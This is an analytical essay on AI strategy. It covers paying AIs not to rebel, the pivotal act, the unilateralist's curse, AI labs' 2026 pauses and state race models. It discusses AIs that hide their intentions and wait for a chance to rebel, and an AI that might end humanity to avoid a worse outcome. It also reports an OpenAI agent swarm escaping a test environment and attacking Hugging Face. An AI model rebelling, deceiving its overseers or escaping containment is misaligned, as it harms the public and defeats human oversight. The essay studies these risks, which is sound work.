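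Ordinary training already changes language models' attitudes to risk. In a study of 50 models, *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) found that training for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty made them more cautious in economic decisions. The paper warns that this can discourage worthwhile risks. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) cites earlier evidence that language models may weight probabilities and dislike losses much as people do. An AI with those habits would not value outcomes along one smooth curve, but Forethought thinks even a loose tendency to prefer likely payments over unlikely victories would help.

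### Where the payments stop working

The AI has to think it is more likely to be paid than to succeed in a rebellion. A very powerful AI that was 99.9% sure of winning would rebel unless it was even more sure that people would pay it. Forethought accepts this and hopes to use earlier, weaker systems to help make later ones safe. But a cautious AI may wait quietly until its chances improve, whereas a bolder one might try early, fail and give everyone a clear warning. Forethought proposes paying cautious systems to reveal themselves, which works only if they believe the offer.

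AIs have good reasons to doubt that developers will pay them as promised. Developers control nearly everything an AI sees, run tests that look like real situations, and often break the promises they make in those tests. Courts would not enforce a contract with an AI. Forethought suggests honesty policies, dedicated teams or charitable trusts to make the payments, and a long record of paying. Small payments help because an AI can see that its developers lose little by keeping their word. They also make it difficult for outsiders to bribe the AI. If an AI thinks there is a 51% chance that its developer will pay $394, and at most a 50% chance that a stranger will pay anything, it refuses the stranger's offer, even if the offer is the universe.

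A stranger problem is that the function 1 − e^(−0.01w) has an upper limit but no lower limit, the same combination that made humanity's survival look bad in the discussion of maxipok. Suppose a sovereign AI measures human welfare on some scale and values it by 1 − e^(−w). A wonderful future of ten units is worth almost 1, extinction is worth 0, and a hell of minus ten units is worth about −22,000. With a one-in-10,000 chance of the hell and a wonderful future otherwise, the expected value would be about −1.2, so the AI would prefer extinction. Forethought acknowledges that such an AI might try to end humanity to prevent something worse, and advises companies not to combine this kind of caution with the aim of maximising welfare.

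Payment reduces the problem but does not remove it. An AI that expects to have money after a catastrophe can use it to improve the outcome a little, and on this curve a small improvement is worth almost as much as preventing the catastrophe. If the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of receiving and spending its payment after a catastrophe, it will obey an instruction that doubles the risk of one. At 90% it will accept a tenfold increase, and at 99.9% a thousandfold increase. Some useful instructions might raise a tiny initial risk more than a thousandfold.

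Forethought thinks this kind of caution fits better with AI that follows instructions within limits, which is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to build. For such an AI, the catastrophe to avoid is a serious breach of its instructions or limits, so obeying is the safest course. But the AI is cautious only about its own resources, and Forethought points out that its owners can design its pay so that it takes bold risks with the owners' resources, as hedge funds do with their traders. A small group planning to seize power could use the same method.

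## The pivotal act and the unilateralist's curse

People who build a safe, correctable AI are still in danger from an unsafe one that someone else builds a year later. Yudkowsky's answer is the pivotal act, a single large action that the first group with powerful AI would take to end the danger from everyone else's. Such an act would be a gamble on behalf of the whole world, and any of several groups might be able to act without asking the others.

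### Why Yudkowsky thinks someone must act

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that one developer's decision not to build AGI only postpones the danger, because hardware and knowledge spread. He expects about five others to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, so a careful developer who wins the race has little time to stop the rest. He thinks an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop them, and says nobody has named a weak, safe act that would be enough. On his account, the developer therefore has to use a system that could kill everyone. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* compares such a system to a nuclear reactor, which needs safety mechanisms to prevent a meltdown.

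Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal act with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks nobody is on course to meet even that standard. He also grants that every pivotal act anyone has thought of lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies the public will seriously discuss.

### How bad the default has to be

Let q be the chance that humanity reaches a decent future if nobody performs the act, and p the chance that the act works. Suppose that a failed act ends in extinction, that D is the decent future, and that G is the future a successful act would bring. Because the default is itself uncertain, the earlier break-even formula gains a factor q:

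p* = q × v(D) / v(G).

The table assumes that D puts a fifth of all reachable resources to good use and that G is the best feasible future. The bounded function is again 1 − e^(−500x).

| Chance of a decent future by default | Linear | Square root | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 10% | 2% | 4.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 10% | 22% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% | 40% | 90% |

If extinction is nearly certain by default, as Yudkowsky believes, all three people would attempt an act with just over a 1% chance of success. If the default is 90% likely to turn out decently, only the person with linear value would attempt one with a 30% chance.

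These figures depend on the act leading to a better future than the default could. But a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense only stops other people's AI, and the world afterwards might be much like the one a lucky default would have produced. If so, D and G are the same, their values cancel, and everyone should act exactly when p is greater than q, so any remaining disagreement about the act must be about the probabilities.

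Concave value can favour a pivotal act when linear value favours waiting, as with an early settlement between rival groups. Suppose that a group that stops every rival would control all AI permanently. The act might offer a 60% chance of a future that uses a fifth of resources, while waiting offers a 40% chance of the best future. The act is then worth 0.12 with linear value and 0.60 with the bounded function, while waiting is worth 0.40 with either.

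### Critch's case against planning for one

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects to the intention as well as the act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he repeats his earlier argument that an institution's willingness to carry out a pivotal act has harmful side effects, which might outweigh the benefit or prevent the act. Governments and other developers who learn of such a plan have reason to hurry, hide their own work or move against the institution first.

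Even small side effects can cancel the benefit of planning a pivotal act. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of building powerful AI first, its act would work 70% of the time, and the default otherwise ends decently 50% of the time. If nobody reacts to the plan, the chance of a decent future is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 54%, four points better than with no plan. If fear of the plan makes other developers race, and the default chance falls from 50% to 45%, the total falls back to 50%. But if the default chance is only 2%, the plan gives at least a 14% chance of a decent future even if it ruins everyone else's chances completely. Critch's objection is therefore strong against people who think a decent future is fairly likely by default, and weak against Yudkowsky, who thinks it is very unlikely.

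Critch agrees that humanity may need to change course, but he wants many people and institutions to do it through a series of smaller steps, which he calls a pivotal process. Although he accepts that this takes more coordination, he thinks it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks. Yudkowsky answered that one of Critch's examples, an "AI immune system", would also need steps outside the Overton window. One commenter on Critch's post suggested that perhaps nobody can yet name a strategy that stays within the window.

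### Ten developers and one bad act

A group can have good intentions and make careful estimates and still be the wrong group to act. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises whenever any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone. Those who judge the step harmful do nothing, so whether it is taken depends on the person with the highest opinion of it.

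Their model has N agents, each of whom wants to act only if the act is good for everyone. Its true value is V\*, which nobody knows. Each agent forms an estimate equal to V\* plus a random error, independent of the other agents' errors. Let F(d) be the chance that an error is no larger than d. An agent acts if the estimate is above zero. If V\* is negative, this takes an error larger than −V\*, which has the probability

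p = 1 − F(−V\*).

The bad act does not happen only if all N agents avoid this mistake, so the probability that somebody acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose that ten AI developers could each carry out an act whose true value is −1. Each estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and acts if the estimate is positive. Each developer then has about a 16% chance of acting. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.841^10, or about 18%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 82%.

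| Number of developers | Chance that someone acts, standard deviation 1 | Chance that someone acts, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 4 | 50% | 77% |
| 10 | 82% | 97.5% |
| 20 | 97% | 99.9% |

Having more developers also makes it more likely that someone will carry out a good act, so the curse has to be weighed against that benefit. If the act is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the average value with one developer is 0.34. With ten, someone almost certainly acts when the act is good, but someone also acts so often when it is bad that the average falls to 0.09.

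Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

### Linear value is no protection

V\* can stand for expected value on any value function, so people with linear value are as exposed to the unilateralist's curse as anyone else. They may be more exposed, because their estimate of the prize depends on how many of the 20 billion reachable galaxies it includes, and errors about that can be enormous. A ceiling on value limits such errors. Doubling the size of the errors raises the chance that at least one of ten developers acts from 82% to 97.5%.

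Developers may also disagree about value itself. Suppose all ten accept that the default has a 90% chance of a decent future and that the act has a 30% chance of the best one. In the earlier table, only those with linear value would act. If each developer has an independent one-in-ten chance of holding that view, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten does. That developer has made no factual mistake, so the others cannot change its mind by sharing information. They could only ask it to defer to the group.

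### How a group can lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, until the group as a whole is expected to act neither too often nor too rarely. They describe several ways to do this.

The group can pool what it knows. If ten developers averaged their estimates, the standard deviation of the error would fall from 1 to about 0.32, and they would almost never approve an act worth −1. But they may not know who the others are, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous to share. They may also still disagree after a thorough discussion.

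A developer can correct for the curse on its own by asking what the act is worth if its estimate is the highest of all, because its decision changes the outcome only in that case. Sensible bidders at auctions do something similar, since the winner is usually whoever has overestimated the prize the most. Bostrom and colleagues work out a case in which the true values of possible acts are themselves normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In that case, two agents should each act only on estimates above 0.54, and four agents only on estimates above 1. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 1.5 for ten agents.

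People can also defer in their actions without changing their opinions. They might follow the law, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though people are unlikely to adopt that rule.

| Rule for ten developers | Chance of an act worth −1 | Chance of an act worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 82% | almost 100% |
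| Each acts only on an estimate above 1.5 | 6% | 97.5% |
| One developer decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| At least six of ten must vote for it | 0.2% | 98.7% |
| All act on the average estimate | 0.08% | 99.9% |

The voting and averaging rows depend heavily on the errors being independent. If all ten developers rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems acquire goals, a vote will repeat the mistake.

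Scientists have followed a rule of this kind. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers together. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. AI developers who tried to pause together would face far more commercial pressure to continue.

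Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical record does not clearly support their principle, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on the LessWrong forum, quotes the admission. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that a bias towards acting alone did some good. For a pivotal act, past successes are weak evidence in any case, because only survivors can look back on them, as in Cowen's game.

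### When one refusal is enough

The same arithmetic applies when any single actor can block a good step. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with the Norse myth of Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld agreed to release if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so Baldr stayed in the underworld. Suppose a step is worth +1 and needs the agreement of ten developers. If each has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that at least one refuses is 82%.

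A joint halt to dangerous AI development is a step of this kind if a single developer can spoil it by carrying on. Both forms of the curse then favor continued development, because it continues if even one developer thinks it wise and stops only if all of them agree to stop. AI companies made their choices in 2026 under roughly these conditions.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause development if the required safety measures were not ready. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, because the danger depends on every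 developer and not on one. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until it meets their standard.

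Whether the second promise applies depends on the least careful rival. If each of four rivals is 70% likely to make a strong case for safety, all four do so only 24% of the time. When rivals are close behind and even one of them is careless, neither promise requires a delay. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop regardless of what the others did.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic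 had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no lab's safety promises were worth anything. This loss of trust matters because conditional promises can solve a collective action problem only if rivals believe that the company will keep them.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI was the next to face the question. In July a swarm of its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that in August the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. In September it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its strongest public model, after poor results in safety tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes these decisions as pacing and says that the new safety requirements slow down releases. Because the decisions followed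 failures in OpenAI's own systems, they show that a developer will sometimes stop in response to evidence about its own models, but not that it would stop because a rival did.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was beginning to speed up the development of its own successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly aligned as OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He thought a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement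 with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators.

These steps resemble the remedies for the curse. Evaluators would give outsiders some of the information that each company now keeps to itself, and common limits would replace each company's own judgement with a shared rule. Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination between companies raise legal problems and would need government support.

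By the end of November, Anthropic had gone a little further on its own. It put off the first, large-scale stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that he wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He argues that a law is needed because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

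Critics doubted that this amounted to much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to a reduction in speed to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check the new one. The company's October filing for its stock market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements there carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But smaller-scale research continued, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes, so some of the lost time will be made up.

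In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar worry about who gets to vote. If only those able to take an action can vote on it, the vote leaves out the people the action would affect and anyone who never developed the ability because they thought the action was wrong. A vote among leading AI companies would exclude both groups.

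### "If we stop, less careful rivals go on"

Anthropic's February argument is a claim about what happens by default, and a simple example shows what must be true for it to hold. Suppose five developers are equally likely to be the first to build dangerous AI, and whoever is first determines the result. One developer is careful and would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time, while each of the others would cause one 20% of the time. If the careful developer stays in the race, the total risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%. If it leaves, one of the other four comes first and the risk is 20%, which is two percentage points higher.

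The gain is small enough that other effects could cancel it. Leaving is better if the careful developer's presence makes everyone hurry and raises every risk by more than a ninth, or if there is more than a 13% chance that the others would stop too and bring the risk down to 5%.

The shape of the value function matters if the careful developer expects to achieve more with success than its rivals would. Suppose it expects to bring about the best feasible future, and expects its rivals to bring about a future that uses a fifth of resources. The table shows how much its presence could multiply everyone's risk before it should prefer to leave.

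| Value function | Value if it stays | Value if it leaves | Largest multiplication of risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.31 | 0.16 | 3.8 times |
| Square root | 0.47 | 0.36 | 2.2 times |
| Bounded | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1.1 times |

A developer with linear value and great faith in itself would stay in the race even if doing so raised its rivals' risk from 20% to about 77%. The unilateralist's curse also applies to its estimate of its own virtue. If all five developers privately believe that they are the careful one, at least four are wrong, and each will use the same argument to carry on. The rivals would then continue partly because each expects the others to.

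### What the evidence says about rivals

There is good evidence that rivals keep going during short delays. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted article hostile to Amodei's plan. The same article quotes Amodei's view that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June of that year, and Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. OpenAI also kept going when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* discusses measurements OpenAI published in November, which already included GPT-6.2 and a further internal model.

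It is less clear that the rivals are less careful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's, but Amodei writes that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI has also held back a model and paused its own training. The February argument depends on a lower risk at one company replacing a higher risk at another, such as 10% instead of 20%, and outsiders cannot yet compare the companies well enough to say that this would happen.

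Whether rivals would follow a longer halt is the hardest part to judge. So far, they have quickly copied easy commitments but hardly any demanding ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed Amodei's proposal and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported the call, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass a common limit on capability until they can monitor their models better. No companies have agreed to it, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

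Amodei's theory makes the February argument harder to defend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic starts a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because recruits and customers reward them. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. If Anthropic's example influences rivals that much, they might also copy some of a serious pause, and the 13% threshold no longer looks unattainable. But companies give up far more by pausing than by adopting a new evaluation policy, and the incentives he describes may be too weak to spread a pause.

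He still calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason is about rivals, so Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included every relevant party. Someone who answers yes is continuing because they expect others to, and better verification could change that expectation. Answering no means thinking the gamble is worth taking even without rivals, which requires showing that the odds justify it.

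## Dominance or negotiated settlement between states

Amodei says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and many people in Washington make the same argument about China. A government that accepts this argument can race to build superintelligence before its rivals and then dominate them, or settle for an agreed share of influence over the future. Since 2024, writers on strategy have proposed four main courses: a decisive lead for one state or alliance, deterrence by threatened sabotage, a joint project of several democracies, and a treaty to slow or halt development.

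### A decisive lead

*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known case for a US lead in AI. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to give its owner a military advantage comparable only with nuclear weapons. He wanted the United States to build it first, far enough ahead to spend some of its lead on safety. Later that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

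Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that an alliance of democracies, which he called an entente, use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped competing. The plan ends in a settlement, but on terms set by the democracies.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that such a race undermines itself. They accept its two assumptions, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. But if both are true, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this in three ways, but each has a flaw. If its rivals had not noticed that superintelligence mattered, there would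 be no race. If it tried to keep the project secret, the energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. If its rivals held back because they expected to win, the race would be close and leave no margin for safety.

Spies make the problem worse. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union, and a rival that can steal the research will keep up. If it can't, it has more reason to attack.

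Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap, because a gradual advance would give others time to catch up or intervene. A sudden leap also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. Even if the system were controlled, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over their own country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

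This argument is strong against anyone who accepts both assumptions, but weaker against a government that wants to stay somewhat ahead in technology generally. Katzke and Futerman describe that position as the dominant view in American politics when they wrote.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of sabotage would deter states from seeking sole control of superintelligence. Any state that tried would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by striking data centres. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

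The amount of deterrence needed to prevent a race depends on how the value of influence grows as a state gains more of it. Suppose a state that races has a 60% chance of winning everything if nobody interferes, and an agreement would give it 40% of influence over the future. With linear value, it will race unless sabotage has at least a one-in-three chance of stopping it. With square-root value, it prefers the agreement without any threat, because 40% of influence is worth about 63% as much as total control, while racing offers only a 60% chance of total control.

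The main objection is that nobody may believe the threat. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Rendall et al. allow that a government might still take the risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. If a strike had a 50% chance of stopping the rival and a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, it would make sense only if the government thought losing the race was more than a fifth as bad as the war.

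Sabotage also requires knowing when to act. AI systems are harder to count than planes or missiles, and estimates of what they can do are often wrong. A state might therefore strike a project that was no threat, or miss one that was.

### A joint project of democracies

MacAskill has worked on the design of a project in which several countries, most of them democracies, would build AGI and then superintelligence together. He told Wiblin that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition to advanced AI, but that five democracies are unlikely to all become authoritarian.

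Suppose each of the five members has an independent 20% chance of turning authoritarian. The chance that all five do is only 0.03%, and the chance that a majority does is about 6%, compared with 20% for a country acting alone. But the chance that at least one does is 67%, so the project is safer than a national one only if no single member can take control of the AI. The chances may also not be independent, since the same technology and political movements could affect every member.

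Wiblin told MacAskill that some readers found the joint project dystopian, because it would have to get rid of its competitors to keep its lead and would then be ideally placed to seize power. MacAskill agreed that this is the main worry, but he thinks the likely alternative is an American project, which would be much more dangerous. That argument would not reassure China, which has little reason to fear a coalition led by the United States any less than the United States alone.

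### A treaty or a shared halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. In the institute's own polling, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is proven safe. Critics answered that a country that stops alone lets its rival win. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba soon afterwards announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

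Katzke and Futerman reply that the critics have misunderstood the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that puts the chance of its rival holding back at q should hold back too if

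10q > 2q + 1 × (1 − q),

which is true when q is above 1/9, or about 11%. The low threshold depends on how good mutual restraint is. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be at least 50% confident in the other.

Inspections could provide that confidence. Successful arms control has usually required weapons that are easy to tell apart from civilian technology, and Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. In 2026 this looks doubtful, because the most capable systems come from companies that sell them to the public, and inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from an ordinary one.

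Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how much states must fear catastrophe for a shared pause to hold. Two states each choose to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, or to pause and take full precautions, which removes the risk but costs speed. Someone still wins in the end, so the pause is closer to a slow, careful race than to a permanent ban. On the scale used earlier, with extinction at 0 and one's own safe victory at 1, everything depends on r, the value of a rival's safe victory. For two equal states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, their formulas give these results:

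- If r is below 0.61, both race.
- If r is between 0.61 and 0.90, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- If r is above 0.90, each pauses whatever the other does.

Under these conditions, anyone who thinks a rival's victory is as bad as extinction (r = 0) will always race. A state that values influence by its square root would join a pause only if it expected the victor to leave it at least 38% of influence.

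Inequality between states makes agreement harder because the weaker state has less reason to accept a mutual pause. If one state would win 80% of the time on equal terms, it should join a pause whenever r is above 0.03, while the weaker state should join only if r is above 0.76. A treaty would have to offer the weaker state something more than safety.

Roussel and colleagues say that the room for a pause looks limited now but is growing because experts and the public are increasingly concerned. They assume that a pause is perfectly safe and that each country acts as a single rational player, and these assumptions favour a pause. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

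### A tenth for certain or a 20% chance of everything

Katzke and Futerman explain why a government might race even though doing so endangers everyone. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government that considers subjection to China as bad as extinction will build it, because 10% is less than 20%.

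The choice can change if extinction is worse than subjection. If China would also lose control 10% of the time, holding back means a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of subjection. Holding back is then better for any government that thinks subjection is less than 44% as bad as extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme view of this kind when he recalled the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He would rather have accepted Nazi slavery than risk ending humanity.

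Suppose a state can have 10% of influence over the future by agreement or a 20% chance of all of it by racing. The state places no value on influence held by others, so a rival's victory is worth 0, the same as extinction. If value is proportional to influence, racing is worth 0.20 and the agreement 0.10. If value is proportional to the square root of influence, the agreement is worth 0.32 and racing is still worth 0.20. The next table adds one complication at a time.

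| Complication | Linear | Square root | Bounded, 1 − e^(−500x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | race | agree | agree |
| The race may end in catastrophe | agree if the chance is above 50% | agree | agree |
| The rival may break the agreement and leave the state with nothing | race | race if the chance is above 37% | race if the chance is above 80% |
| A rival's victory is worse than extinction | agree if its value is below −0.125 | agree | agree |

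If a rival's victory is worth nothing to a state with linear value, only a very high risk of catastrophe would make it choose an agreement over a race, because a catastrophe would take away only its 20% chance of winning. If influence in the rival's hands is worth half as much to the state as its own, the agreement is worth 0.55 and the race 0.60 before accounting for catastrophe, so a risk above about 8% is enough to make it agree. If the rival's influence is worth nine-tenths as much, the threshold falls to about 1%. How much two countries' values overlap can therefore matter more than whether value is linear or diminishing.

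The risk of betrayal can make a cautious state race. Racing becomes the better choice when the probability of betrayal exceeds 37%, assuming that a betrayed state has no chance of recovering. If it kept half its original chance of winning, the threshold would rise to 54%, and if it could rejoin the race with its full original chance of 20%, even certain betrayal would not make racing better. A treaty therefore most needs inspections that catch cheating early enough for the other side to respond.

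Fear of a rival's dominance favours agreement here, although it is usually an argument for racing. This state would lose the race 80% of the time, so the worse it considers losing, the less it should want to race. If a rival's victory is worth −0.5, even a state with linear value should sign an agreement with up to a 50% chance of ending in betrayal and defeat. This fear justifies racing only if no agreement is available, or if the rival would be more likely to win under the agreement than in a race.

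A government that ranks a rival's victory below extinction can also have a strange preference for a more dangerous race. With the rival's victory again valued at −0.5, a race is worth −0.20. Adding a 50% chance of an accident that kills everyone raises its value to −0.10, because the accident would sometimes prevent the rival from winning.

Suppose two states are in a race that carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and each values the future in proportion to the share it controls. If the weaker state has a 20% chance of winning when catastrophe is avoided, it should reject an offer of 10% but accept any share above 14%. The stronger should accept any share above 56%, which leaves 30% to bargain over. But if each state believes it has a 70% chance of winning and sees only a 10% risk of catastrophe, each will demand 63%, and no division can satisfy both. If value instead rises with the square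 root of a state's share, each would accept 40%, so they could agree despite their overconfidence.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the risks that AI developers take. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds the first AI. The winner's s is the probability that this AI is safe; otherwise it is a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e, for enmity, measures how much the team minds losing to a rival.

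Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra chance of winning is worth e × s. But it also makes its own AI less safe by ε, which matters in the one case in n when it wins. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (n × e),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety is therefore lower if there are more teams or more enmity, or if μ is small, so that cutting corners matters more than skill.

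If every team knows every other team's capability, only the two strongest teams matter. Let Δ be the leader's advantage. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It will do this if s − Δ is more than s × (1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/e, or full safety if its advantage is larger than e. The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 1.

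| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information increases the danger. Teams that know they are nearly level cut their precautions to almost nothing, while teams that don't know the gap act as though it were average. This complicates a treaty, because inspections that show whether a rival is obeying the rules may also show how close it is to winning.

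The model also gives some support for seeking a decisive lead, since a leader whose advantage exceeds e takes full precautions. Aschenbrenner wanted this kind of safety margin. It works only if the rival stays in the race and does not attack, which Katzke and Futerman think is unlikely.

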